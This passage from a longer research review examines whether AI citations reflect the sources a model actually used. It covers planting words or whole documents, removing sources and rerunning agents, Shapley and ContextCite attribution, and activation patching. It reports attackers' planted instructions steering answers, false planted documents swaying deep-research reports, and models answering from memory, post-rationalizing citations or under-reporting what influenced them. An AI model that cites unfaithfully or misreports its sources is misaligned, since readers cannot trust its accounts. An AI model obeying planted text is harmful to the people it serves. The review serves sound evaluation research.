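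The control matters most when the answer has already cited the passage for another sentence. Suppose an answer about the four-day week cites a news story for the length of the trial and the official evaluation for its results. The investigator copies words about the results into the news story, asks again, and checks whether the new answer cites the story anywhere. It probably will, because the sentence about the trial's length still needs that citation.

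In Khan and Bhuyan's data, the raw rate for such passages was between 79% and 90%. The control rate was 100%, because the program had picked only passages that the answer already cited. The attributable rate was therefore negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. The high raw rate resulted from how the program selected passages, so it can't show whether the model cited them through post-rationalization.

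The problem goes away if the program checks only the sentence that supplied the planted words. With that check, the control rate was almost zero and the attributable rate was 11 to 20%, although three of the four question sets had too few cases for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues ran no control, but this flaw does not explain their 55% because they also checked citations for the particular statement.

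### Rates for four models

Khan and Bhuyan's main measure uses retrieved passages that the answer hadn't cited. They applied it to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and three search agents that other researchers had trained from it. Two of these, Search-R1 and ReSearch, are the agents that often didn't use the retrieved text in their written thoughts. The third, R-Search, was also trained by reinforcement learning to give correct final answers, with extra rewards for steps in its search. Because all three agents were trained from the same base model, any difference from it should come from their training.

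| Question set | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The base model's rates are far below the 57% for Command R+ on the same kind of passage. One likely reason is that Command R+ could add the planted passage to its existing citations, whereas Qwen had to replace the original citation. Khan and Bhuyan also kept every case in the denominator. The models differ too, so the two studies don't show how much each factor contributed.

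All four models had their lowest rates on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these differences explains the lower rates. A model's rate on one question set is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

### Does training for correct answers improve citations?

Search-R1 and ReSearch had higher rates than the base model on some sets and lower rates on others, with no clear pattern, and chance could explain every difference. R-Search had a higher rate than the base model on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth, at 3.0 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8). That difference was no longer significant in two further checks that used random passages and a looser scoring rule.

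This is what one would expect from the reward, since an agent that finds the right answer and cites the wrong passage loses nothing.

The study can't rule out a modest improvement, though. Khan and Bhuyan calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, training would have had to halve the base model's 14% rate to reach that. The study could easily have missed a reduction of a third.

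Khan and Bhuyan also turned searching off and gave every model the same five passages. This keeps the comparison fair but doesn't show how the agents cite when they choose their own sources. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model, so its rate comes from fewer and possibly easier questions. The study didn't include a model trained on the same data by ordinary fine-tuning, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from the effect of the data.

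Some newer training methods reward citations. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), a judge model scores whether the cited documents contain every step needed to reach the answer, and deducts points for irrelevant ones. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) proposes rewards for factual grounding and for how well the pieces of evidence connect, because rewarding only the answer misses shortcuts and hallucinations. The first method clearly rewards citing documents that support the answer, and the second appears to as well. A model could earn these rewards by answering from memory and then finding the right page to cite.

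Khan and Bhuyan suggest using the planting test in training, with a penalty whenever the citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute, since a program can do the scoring without a judge model. But a model might learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage, which would improve its score without making its citations reflect use.

### How much a moved citation proves

When the citation moves to the cartoon summary, it shows that a few matching words can determine where the model places a citation. The first citation could still have been faithful, because the model may well have read Ledger's name in the Ledger article. Khan and Bhuyan therefore claim too much when they estimate that one citation in seven is unfaithful. On the three Wikipedia-based question sets, about one citation in eight (145 of 1,123) moved to another passage once that passage contained four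 words of the answer.

One could also object to calling the second citation unfaithful. The text about the Joker ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which comes close to saying that Ledger plays the Joker. The model had instructions to answer only from the passages, so it may have cited this one to follow them. It might even have taken the name from the planted words on the second run, in which case the new citation would be faithful. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this objection and say they have not checked a sample by hand to see how often it applies.

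The results for random passages give a little evidence on whether the model reads the planted words as part of a statement about the Joker. If it does, the words should attract fewer citations in a text about something else. The attributable rates did fall, to between about half and three quarters of the main rates: 10.8% on Natural Questions, 4.4% on QAMPARI, 7.6% on HAGRID and 2.1% on RAGTruth. The passage's topic therefore seems to matter, but much of the effect remains when the topic doesn't fit.

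Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025) tried a more direct check in the published version of their paper, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*. They took the cases where Command R+ had cited a planted passage and gave the model that passage alone. It produced the original statement in 14 to 21% of cases, compared with 30 to 43% when it received passages it had originally cited. They conclude that most planted passages did not contain the claim. That is probably right, especially for a bare name in a speech by Nixon, but the check is weak because the model usually failed to reproduce the statement even from the original sources.

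Planting words that contradict the claim would better distinguish the two explanations. If an investigator added "Heath Ledger never played the Joker" to the cartoon summary, a model that cites by matching words might still cite the summary as support for the claim that he did, but a model that cites by meaning would not.

### Citations that stay where they are

A citation can also pass the test without being faithful. If a model answered from memory that Ledger played the Joker and then searched carefully for support, it would cite the Ledger article both times. Planting text detects only careless matching, so it misses post-rationalization when the model finds the right page.

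Abbas, Zia and Windridge (*Cited but Unused*, 2026) looked for these cases by picking a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, usually a date, replacing it everywhere in the passages with a false one, and asking the question again. If the model gives the false number, it followed the passages, and if it repeats the original, it answered from memory.

In one case, researchers changed the founding date of the Seljuk Empire to 1866 in the passages given to Qwen2.5-7B. The model still answered 1037, the correct date, and cited two of the altered passages. In another case, it followed the altered passages and wrote that the first iPhone came out in 1967. By this test, the iPhone answer is faithful to its source, although it is false.

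Across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers that the test could classify came from memory. Within the Qwen family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest, at 14 billion parameters. In the four largest of the six models, 89 to 100% of the answers from memory carried a citation, about the same share as answers from the passages, so a reader could not have told the two kinds of answer apart by whether they had a citation.

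These rates depend heavily on how far the new number is from the original. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 4.6% when the researchers moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A model may reject an absurd date even if it relied on the original passage, so the smallest change probably gives the best estimate. With that change, the rate for the 14-billion-parameter model was 8.5%.

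The edit must also change every copy of the number. Abbas and colleagues at first changed each passage's text but not its title, so a model could still read the true date in the title. Fixing this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

The test may also miss some reliance on memory. Qwen2.5-7B could state the correct number without any passages in 220 of the classified cases, yet in 191 of those it followed the false number when the passages contained one. The experiment shows which source the model follows when the passage and its memory disagree, but not which it uses when they agree, as they usually do.

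### Stronger models and longer reports

Apart from Command R+, the models in these experiments have at most 14 billion parameters. They answered short factual questions, usually from five fixed passages, so the results may not carry over to a system that finds its own pages and writes from notes. Someone with an open-source system could plant words in the notes given to the model that writes the report, but would need many runs to rule out chance.

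Stronger models may also notice the tampering. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, Qwen2.5-14B gave the planted date but also mentioned the real one and objected that the source looked wrong in 140 cases, about a quarter of its total. The 7-billion-parameter version did so once. A strong model might similarly recognise four stray words at the end of a passage as an error. It would then keep its citation, but we would learn little from that about how it cites ordinary pages.

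The closest test on current models uses suggestions from users instead of retrieved passages. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven commercial models 1,708 questions, each with a suggested answer, and told the models to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer in at most one of four runs without the suggestion.

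| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% |

When a suggestion influenced the answer, nine of the eleven models credited it at most 31% of the time. GPT-5 mini often credited suggestions that influenced its answer, but it credited those that made no difference almost as often. So a more capable model does not necessarily report its sources accurately. These percentages are not estimates of how often a model's citations are faithful, because a model may treat a user's hint differently from a web page.

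Zhou and colleagues also trained small models to name a piece of information only if removing it would have changed the answer. For Qwen3-8B, balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. This measure averages the scores on influential and non-influential information, and guessing gives 0.50. On passages from a benchmark not used in training, balanced accuracy rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84. Rewarding accurate reports of use therefore seems to work, at least for short answers, whereas rewarding correct answers did not. The training has to cover several kinds of source, because a version trained only on user suggestions became worse at crediting search results.

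In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested long reports by planting whole documents among those the systems could retrieve. They wrote the documents for 100 research tasks, each document supporting a false conclusion. They tested two open-source systems, each with three models, and Gemini Deep Research. None of the reports adopted the false conclusion without a planted document, but 54.7% did on average with one.

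Because the control rate was zero, the planted documents almost certainly caused those false conclusions. This is much better evidence of reliance than a citation that follows four words. But Zhu and colleagues scored only whether a report endorsed the conclusion, not which page it cited. Recording the citations in the same experiment would show how often a report cites the planted document for the false conclusion, and how often it cites another page.

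## Removing a source and running the research again

To learn what a real source contributed to a report, an investigator can remove the page, run the system again, and see whether the report changes. This experiment, called a counterfactual rerun, tests reliance directly. Planting a document instead shows what the system does with a source that someone added.

### Influence as a difference

Let *v* be whatever the investigator measures, such as the probability that the report on the four-day week claims output held steady. The influence of a page is the value with every page present minus the value with that page gone:

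influence of page A = *v*(all pages) − *v*(all pages except A)

If the claim appears in 90% of runs with the official evaluation and in 40% without it, the evaluation's influence is the difference, 0.5. Researchers call this test leave-one-out. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026), a survey, applies the same formula to any event in an agent's run, including actions and pages.

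The result depends on when in the run the investigator removes the page. One option is to remove it at the writing stage, by deleting the notes that came from it and asking the model to write the report again. This leaves all the earlier searches unchanged. The investigator can also remove the page during the search, by going back to the point where the agent received it, deleting it, and letting the agent continue. Every later query, page and note may then be different.

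The first test would not detect the influence of the blog post that led the agent to the Icelandic trial, because the official evaluation is already in the notes by the time the model writes. In the second test, the agent might never find the trial. A source can also have a larger effect in the first test than in the second. Removing a news story with a key figure from the notes also removes the figure from the report, but if the story is removed during the search, the agent may look again and find the figure elsewhere.

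*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) separates a step's direct effect, measured with all later steps held fixed, from its total effect, which includes the changes it causes in later steps. The two can have opposite signs. For example, a page might support a claim and also prompt the agent to look for criticism of it, which then weakens the claim. The page's total effect could be close to zero even though it influenced the claim in both ways.

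### When two pages carry the same fact

Suppose the official evaluation (page A) and a news story (page B) both state that output held steady. The probability of the claim is 0.9 with A, B or both, and 0.2 with neither. Removing either page alone leaves the probability at 0.9, so leave-one-out gives each page an influence of zero. Removing both lowers the probability by 0.7.

In an example from *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025), a model has to say when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One text it receives is an instruction planted by an attacker to answer "April 22, 2025", and another is a genuine announcement with the same date. Deleting either text changes little, so leave-one-out may miss the attack. Giving the model one text at a time doesn't solve the problem in general, because some claims need two texts. For example, it takes both "Alice is taller than Bob"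 and "Bob is taller than Charlie" to show that Alice is taller than Charlie.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the contributors, deals with both cases. Imagine that the pages arrive one at a time. Each page gets credit for the change in probability when it arrives, and the credit is averaged over every possible order:

| Order of arrival | Credit to A | Credit to B |
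|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| B, then A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The two values add up to 0.7, the full effect of having the pages. For *n* pages the formula is

φ(A) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] × [ *v*(R with A) − *v*(R) ]

where R runs over every set of pages that leaves out A, and |R| is the number of pages in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the pages in R arrive before A.

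Now suppose the claim needs both pages, so its probability is 0.9 with both and 0.2 otherwise. The Shapley values are again 0.35 each. Leave-one-out gives each page 0.7, which adds up to twice the real effect. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes the same double counting for failures that happen only if two steps both go wrong. So the Shapley value divides the credit sensibly but doesn't show whether the report would still make the claim without one of the pages. For a reader who learns that page A was retracted, the leave-one-out figure is more useful. An even better test would remove page A and every page that copied from it.

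Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because they require measuring *v* for every combination of pages. Two pages have 4 combinations, ten have 1,024, and twenty have more than a million. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calculates such values for retrieved documents and describes this as feasible only for small numbers of them. One step of its method also assumes that the documents are independent, which the paper calls unrealistic for documents retrieved for a single question. Sampling random orders instead of using all of them reduces the computation, but Wang and colleagues found that a small sample gives poor results and a large one is slow on long inputs.

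### ContextCite and the methods that followed

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a cheaper method that estimates the influence of every sentence from a few dozen random removals:

1. Split the text given to the model into sources, usually sentences.
2. Delete a random selection, with each sentence having an even chance of staying, and calculate how probable the model's original statement would be with what remains. Repeat this, for example, 32 times.
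3. Fit a simple model that gives each sentence a weight and predicts the result of a removal by adding up the weights of the remaining sentences. Those weights are the influence scores.

In one example, about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would have needed 98. Fewer removals can be enough because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and the fitting procedure (called LASSO) favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

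The simple model predicts the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because adding weights could otherwise produce a probability above 1. A plain fit to all four combinations in the example of pages A and B gives both pages the same positive weight, which reveals the redundancy that leave-one-out misses. But a sum of weights can't represent the fact that either page alone is enough, so the fitted model predicts a probability of about 0.38 with neither page, when the true value is 0.2.

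More duplication makes the problem worse. If ten news stories repeat a figure from one press release, a random removal takes out all ten only about once in 1,024 tries. With 32 removals, the investigator would almost certainly never see the figure disappear, and all ten stories would seem to have no influence.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small open models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, it matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods. When they planted a malicious instruction in the text, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. Unlike a citation check, the method can find a page that the model misread.

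Later methods mostly try to make this practical for longer inputs. Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite did less well on long texts, so TracLLM searches in groups. To find the five most influential of 200 passages, it makes ten groups of 20, scores each group, keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until single passages remain. It identified 89% of the malicious passages that one attack had planted in a set of questions. According to *AttnTrace* (2025), TracLLM still takes hundreds of seconds per answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) points out that ContextCite needs new removals for every example. Both papers therefore use signals inside the model.

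*MaxShapley* (2025) calculates exact Shapley values for AI search answers with much less computation, using judgements of how well each source supports the answer's key points. This may be a fair way to divide payment among publishers. But it measures support, so a page the model never used could still earn credit.

Neither Cohen-Wang and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested their method on a full deep-research report. With an open-source system, an investigator could apply ContextCite to the final writing step, treating each note as a source. Repetition within the report would make this difficult, because ContextCite calculates the probability of a statement given everything the model wrote before it. If the introduction already gives the fall in sick leave, the model can repeat the figure from there in the conclusion, and deleting the original note will hardly change the probability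 of the later statement. The investigator would have to test the sentence where the figure first appears. None of these methods, used this way, would detect a page that influenced only the search.

### Pages that matter for the next search

In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) measured that kind of influence by deleting documents in the middle of a run. Their agent, built on the small open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 HotpotQA questions, searching Wikipedia up to four times for each. For each document the agent had read, they restored the run to the step where the agent read it, deleted the document and let the agent continue. After dropping runs that ended in a single turn, they had 23,322 observations.

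One question asked for the party of the sixth governor of Hawaii, who had passed bills on global warming. The agent first found a passage saying that Linda Lingle was the sixth governor. The passage doesn't mention her party, so someone who had only this passage could not answer the question. But the agent put her name into its next query, and that search found the answer. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues call such a document bridge evidence. (Elsewhere they write that the agent also read at the first step that Lingle was Hawaii's first Republican governor since 1962. In that case it might have managed without the first passage, so the example explains the idea better than it proves it.)

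Each document received two scores. Stand-alone usefulness measured how much a model's answer improved when the model received only that document, compared with receiving nothing. Causal usefulness combined how much deleting the document worsened the final answer, worsened the next query, and added turns. The correlation between the two scores was −0.026, practically zero.

| | Deleting it hurt the run | Deleting it did not |
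|---|---|---|
| Useful on its own | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| Not useful on its own | 35.7% | 61.0% |

The 35.7% are the bridge documents. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses of this figure. Only 3.3% of the observations counted as useful on their own, partly because a single Wikipedia paragraph can seldom answer a question that needs two. Deleting the document hurt the run in 36.85% of cases. If the two scores were independent, the bridge group would be 0.967 × 36.85% = 35.6% of the observations, almost the same as the observed share, so its size adds little information beyond the correlation. When they repeated the analysis with search-engine scores in place of stand-alone usefulness, they got 27.2%, but had to leave out 59% of the observations. They also caution that the results describe one agent, and that a model can give different results even with identical settings.

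The combined score also calls for caution because it counts a document as causally useful even if deleting it added one turn and changed nothing else. On average, deleting a document added 0.13 turns but made the final answer and the next query very slightly better. An agent may well take a different path after any change to its input, even the loss of an irrelevant paragraph, and some of those paths will be longer. Some of the 35.7% are probably such cases. One could measure how many by swapping one irrelevant paragraph for another and counting how often the run got worse.

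The evidence on names is more convincing. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues checked which names from the documents appeared in the agent's next query. Names concentrated in relevant documents appeared 6.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% for names found only in irrelevant ones. This fits the idea that documents steer the search by supplying names. An attempt to show that the useful names came mainly from bridge documents was inconclusive.

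### Removing what the agent visited but did not cite

The attribution gap is the number of pages an agent visited but did not cite, and it doesn't show whether those pages affected the answer. Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026) tested this in *Why Neighborhoods Matter* using a knowledge graph, a database whose entries for people, places or works are joined by labelled links. An agent moved from entry to entry, read the attached texts and answered with citations. It typically visited about twelve entries and cited two.

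For each question, Terrenzi and colleagues altered the graph according to what the agent had visited and cited, then ran a fresh agent on it. They started with 30 questions and set aside five that the model could answer without the graph. The results for their main agent on the other 25 were:

| Change to the graph | Answers that changed | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (original run) | – | 19 |
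| Cited entries removed | 76% | 9 |
| As many random uncited entries removed | 31% | 21 |
| Visited but uncited entries removed | 32% | 17 |
| Visited but uncited entries kept, contents hidden | 40% | 18 |
| Everything except the cited entries removed | 40% | 17 |

The cited entries clearly mattered. Without them the agent got 9 questions right, and without the same number of random entries it got 21.

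The evidence on uncited entries is much weaker. Removing about ten uncited entries changed 32% of answers, hardly more than the 31% changed by removing two random entries. The number of correct answers fell by two. Terrenzi and colleagues conclude that the uncited context "is not merely incidental". Accuracy also fell in the three other systems they tested, by one to three questions, which supports their conclusion, but all four systems used the same model and the same 25 questions.

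Terrenzi and colleagues offer two explanations for such a drop. The agent may have relied on evidence in the uncited entries, or those entries may have shown it where to look next. To separate the two, they hid the entries' contents but left the entries in place. If the entries mattered only for showing the agent where to look, it should do nearly as well as before. For the main agent, hiding the contents gave one more correct answer than removing the entries, but also changed more answers. For the other three systems, it did more damage than removal. Terrenzi and colleagues think this is because they hid the entries' descriptions as well as their texts, which also removed some of the information about where to look. The experiment therefore doesn't settle which explanation is right.

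The paper also doesn't report how often the answers change when the agent runs again on an unchanged graph. If they changed 30% of the time, the effect of removing random or uncited entries on the answers would be indistinguishable from that variation.

### Separating the removal from chance

Identical runs of a commercial system can cite almost entirely different sources. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, gave Google's deep-research system the same open-ended prompt about cybersecurity ten times on one day. For each pair of reports, they divided the number of web addresses that both cited by the number that either cited. The median was just over 0.01, so two reports with about 79 addresses each typically had one or two in common. The same measure was higher, at 0.12, for the organisations, products and other names the reports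 mentioned. The study used only one prompt, and different addresses can lead to the same information. Still, if an investigator blocked one page and nearly all the citations changed, they couldn't attribute the change to the block, because it could have happened anyway.

Much of the variation between runs seems to come from the search. *TaxoBench* (2026) found that runs differed very little when models received fixed inputs, and more when they did their own research. The experiment is therefore easier to control if you remove the source at the writing stage.

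Randomness early in a run also makes the answers vary more than randomness later on. Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, kept the search results as constant as they could and allowed randomness in only one step at a time. They ran each of 20 questions ten times per setting, using two levels of randomness and varying three parts of the agent. At the lower level, averaged over the three parts, two runs gave different answers about 51% of the time when the first step was random and 32% when the third was. A page that the agent reads early has more chance to shape the report, but its influence is also harder to measure.

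The remedy is to restart the run from the same point many times with the page and many times without it, then compare how often the claim appears. *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability* (2026), a study of agents that answer questions about videos, uses the same number of control replays as altered ones, so that the noise cancels on average. Ten runs of each may be too few. Suppose the claim appears in nine of ten runs with the official evaluation and five of ten without it. If the evaluation made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

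Comparing the altered runs with the single original run would be a mistake, because everything after the change is also randomly regenerated. Mahale shows this with an artificial chain of four steps, in which one early step has no connection to the outcome and the next largely decides it. Redrawing either step and rerunning the rest of the chain appears to lower the outcome by 0.50. With control runs restarted from the same point, the irrelevant step would show no effect.

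Mahale's solution is to reuse the original random draws in the altered run. The irrelevant step then scores exactly zero, but the decisive step also scores zero in about one run in ten, because its direct and indirect effects cancel. A single zero therefore doesn't prove that a step had no effect.

Setting a model's "temperature" to zero turns off its deliberate randomness but doesn't make it repeatable either. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at this setting produced 80 different outputs. The calculations vary slightly with how many requests the server is handling at once. Special software can prevent this, and Shah reports that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed produces the same output every time. Where some variation remains, Mahale argues that researchers should not report any effect smaller than the difference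 between two replays in which nothing was changed.

Deleting a source can also change the report in ways unrelated to the source's content. Mahale avoids removing steps because doing so puts the system in a situation that would never occur in practice. Notes that refer to a missing source are an example. Replacing the page with a similar one on another subject would be a useful check.

The web keeps changing. *DR Tulu* (2025), a paper on training deep-research models, repeated 100 Google queries about a week apart and got unstable results. Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) observe in *Deep Research Bench* that earlier evaluations of web research agents did not control for such changes. Saving the pages from the original run solves only part of the problem, because when one page is removed, the agent may request others that nobody saved. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues avoided the problem by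 searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia.

### Cost and access

A thorough test of 50 pages, with ten reruns for each page plus ten control runs, would take 510 runs. OpenAI says a report takes 5 to 30 minutes, so explaining one report would take between 42 and 255 hours of research. Restarting from the middle would save some of that time, but the control runs would also have to start at the point where each page came in, so more of them would be needed. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) ran most systems 64 times per question, but cost limited it to eight runs per question for OpenAI's o4-mini deep research. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues consider such replays far too expensive to use in training, even for their small agent.

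It would make sense to test only the pages behind a report's main conclusions. A method like ContextCite could identify pages to remove at the writing stage. The log could help identify pages that mattered earlier. For example, if a page introduced a name just before the agent searched for that name, the page is a good candidate for removal.

Outsiders can seldom do any of this with a commercial system. They can't restart a run halfway, delete a page from the agent's notes, or keep the random draws the same. ContextCite also requires the probability of a given statement, which a finished report doesn't include. Pykälä and Kaski couldn't tell how much of the variation came from the search and how much from the writing, because Google's developer interface doesn't separate them. A ChatGPT user can limit the research to chosen websites and run it again with one site left off the list, but this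 restarts the whole process and removes a whole site instead of a single page. The user would need many repetitions to detect any effect that wasn't very large.

The companies could run these tests themselves or keep records that would let others run them, including the random draws behind each step. European law doesn't yet require this. The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in credit decisions, to keep automatic logs, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that duty for many of them from August 2026 to December 2027. As Mahale reads the Act, even then the logs won't have to show how the parts of a system affected one another in a particular case.

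## Looking inside the model for what produces a citation

A language model can write the same text whether it read a fact on a page or learned it in training. It gives every possible next token a probability. If training has already made "Kampala" the most probable answer to a question about Uganda's capital, a page that says so might raise the probability from 90% to 99% without changing the text. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* that this is common, because search systems often retrieve pages that were also in the training data.

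The two routes may still leave different traces in the model's calculations. Anyone with the model's weights can record those calculations and change them midway.

### Patching one part of the computation

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through 32 layers. Researchers call the numbers produced along the way activations. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. As a useful simplification, researchers often treat the heads as the source of information from the page and the MLPs as the source of facts learned in training.

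Activation patching tests which parts of a model affect a given behaviour. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that lead to different behaviour and saves the activations. The researcher then reruns one prompt, replacing one part's activations with those saved from the other run. If the behaviour changes, that part carries information that affects it.

Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, used this technique to study when Llama adds a citation. They took questions about single facts and gave the model one document with each. The instructions told the model to cite a relevant document as [1], and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. Each question ran twice:

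1. With a relevant document, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the model gave its answer and started a citation.
2. With an irrelevant sentence of the same form and length, it ended the sentence without one.

The measure is *d*, the model's raw score for an opening bracket minus its raw score for a full stop. The effect of a patch on the irrelevant run is

score = (*d* patched − *d* irrelevant) / (*d* relevant − *d* irrelevant)

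Suppose *d* is 3 with the relevant document and −5 with the irrelevant one. A patch that raises *d* from −5 to −1 scores 4/8, or 0.5, because it closes half the gap. Patching in the other direction shows how easily a patch can remove a citation the model would have made.

### Many parts and a matching name

No single part of the model controls the citation. In the first layer, the MLP adds information to the word "Uganda" in the document, and this information then reaches the word "Uganda" in the question. Although the question is identical in both runs, replacing the activations at that one word was enough to restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss suggest that these activations mark the name as one that also appears in the document.

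Between layers 10 and 20, many heads and MLPs each contribute a little. Restoring a single part typically recovered 10 to 30% of the citing behaviour, while corrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it. Later parts raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop. Van Dort and Heuss think several conditions must all hold before the model cites, which would explain why a citation is easier to prevent than to produce.

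They conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow cues such as matching names. This fits the planting experiments, in which four copied words could move a citation. But their design makes name matching easy to find, because the relevant document both names Uganda and gives its capital, while the irrelevant one normally does neither. A third document that names Uganda but not its capital, such as "Uganda exports coffee", would help show whether the name alone is enough to produce a citation.

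### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss tested the parts of the model they had identified by multiplying those parts' outputs by a constant. Multiplying by 1.2 restored over 90% of the missing citations to relevant documents and hardly affected the answers. Multiplying by 0.6 suppressed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of factual accuracy, though 13 cases are too few for a precise rate.

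On the full set of questions, amplifying these parts of the model produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, while weakening them reduced both. So the parts partly control how much the model cites in general, and a citation restored by amplifying them isn't evidence that the model used the document.

Amplifying the same parts helped much less with HotpotQA questions, which require several documents. An answer counted as correctly cited only if it cited every required document and no others. Amplification raised the share of correctly cited answers from 0.1% to 2.4% across 6,808 questions. Some answers failed because of their format, such as writing "from Document 1" instead of the bracketed number. Even so, making the model more inclined to cite was clearly not enough to make it choose the right documents.

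### Does the model cite separately from answering?

Van Dort and Heuss argue that a citation can come from a separate process that runs alongside the answering. They reason that if the citation depended on using the document, the activations at the answer itself ("Kampala") should be among the strongest influences on the citation. They found that other activations mattered more.

The patching results don't show that answering and citing use different parts of the model, because van Dort and Heuss, as they acknowledge, did not trace how the model produces the answer. They also describe the answer token as the place where earlier signals gather before the citation, which is hard to reconcile with giving it a minor role. On HotpotQA, amplifying the citation parts also raised the share of correct answers from 55% to 64%, which suggests that some of those parts help with answering too.

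A weak effect at one token is also poor evidence that the token doesn't matter. Yu and colleagues found that patching the last token had almost no effect on the signal they were studying, but adding noise at every token across several layers weakened it, sometimes drastically. They think later layers can recover the missing information from elsewhere.

The patching supports a narrower claim, that the identified parts influence whether Llama prints a citation and that changing them can add one while leaving the answer almost unchanged. It remains unknown whether the model took "Kampala" from the document.

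Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, found a closer link between answering and reporting a source. The researchers asked four open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, whether the answer each had just given came from the document or from its own knowledge. Before asking, they edited the activations the model had stored for the earlier text.

Deleting or replacing the document at this point never changed the reply. The researchers then replaced the stored activations for the question and answer with those from a run with the same words but a different kind of document. This changed the reply in every eligible case. The reply therefore depended on something the model had stored while answering, rather than on rereading the document.

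Adjusting the same kind of activations while a model answered could also change whether the answer came from a document or from the model's memory. Given a document that said the capital of France was Tokyo, a model might switch from "Tokyo" to "Paris", or the reverse. Across two models and both directions, the adjustments switched 51 to 85% of answers. Random adjustments of the same size switched at most 4% of answers in three of the four tests and 24% in the other.

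Afendulev and colleagues do not establish whether the stored information reflects use of the document or only that a relevant document was available, and neither do van Dort and Heuss. The two results can also both be right, since answering a direct question about a source may work differently from adding a citation mid-sentence.

### Using gradients to link words to documents

Another approach starts from the words of the answer and looks for the passages that influenced them. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, introduced a method called MIRAGE, which has two steps:

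1. At each word of the answer, compare the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the documents. Keep the words where the documents make the most difference.
2. For each of those words, find what the model would have written without the documents. Then calculate the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change to each document word would shift the model's preference between the two. The documents containing the highest-scoring words become the citations.

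On short answers in five languages, MIRAGE agreed with human annotators 79 to 87% of the time, depending on its settings. An entailment test that used machine translation scored 84%. But the annotators judged only whether a document supported the answer.

In one example, a model wrote that people can prevent false alarms by entering a code on the keypad. One of its documents said that the code stops the siren once a false alarm has started. MIRAGE didn't link the model's sentence to any document, which Qi and colleagues count as a success because the document doesn't support the claim. But the wording is so similar that the model may well have misread the document. If it did, a measure of influence should have linked the sentence to it.

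The first step also discards words that the model would have written anyway. A fact that is both on the page and in the model's memory may therefore get no citation, even if the model read it from the page.

### Testing attention against actual removal

Using attention weights takes less extra computation because the model calculates them anyway. They show how much each head draws on each earlier token. *OmniTrace* (2026) averages them over all heads in the last third of the layers and adds up the weight on each source.

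Heads do different jobs, however. In an example about American football from *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, one head focused on the field-goal distances mentioned in the answer, while two others focused on seemingly unrelated text. The paper's method, AT2, therefore learns how much to trust each head:

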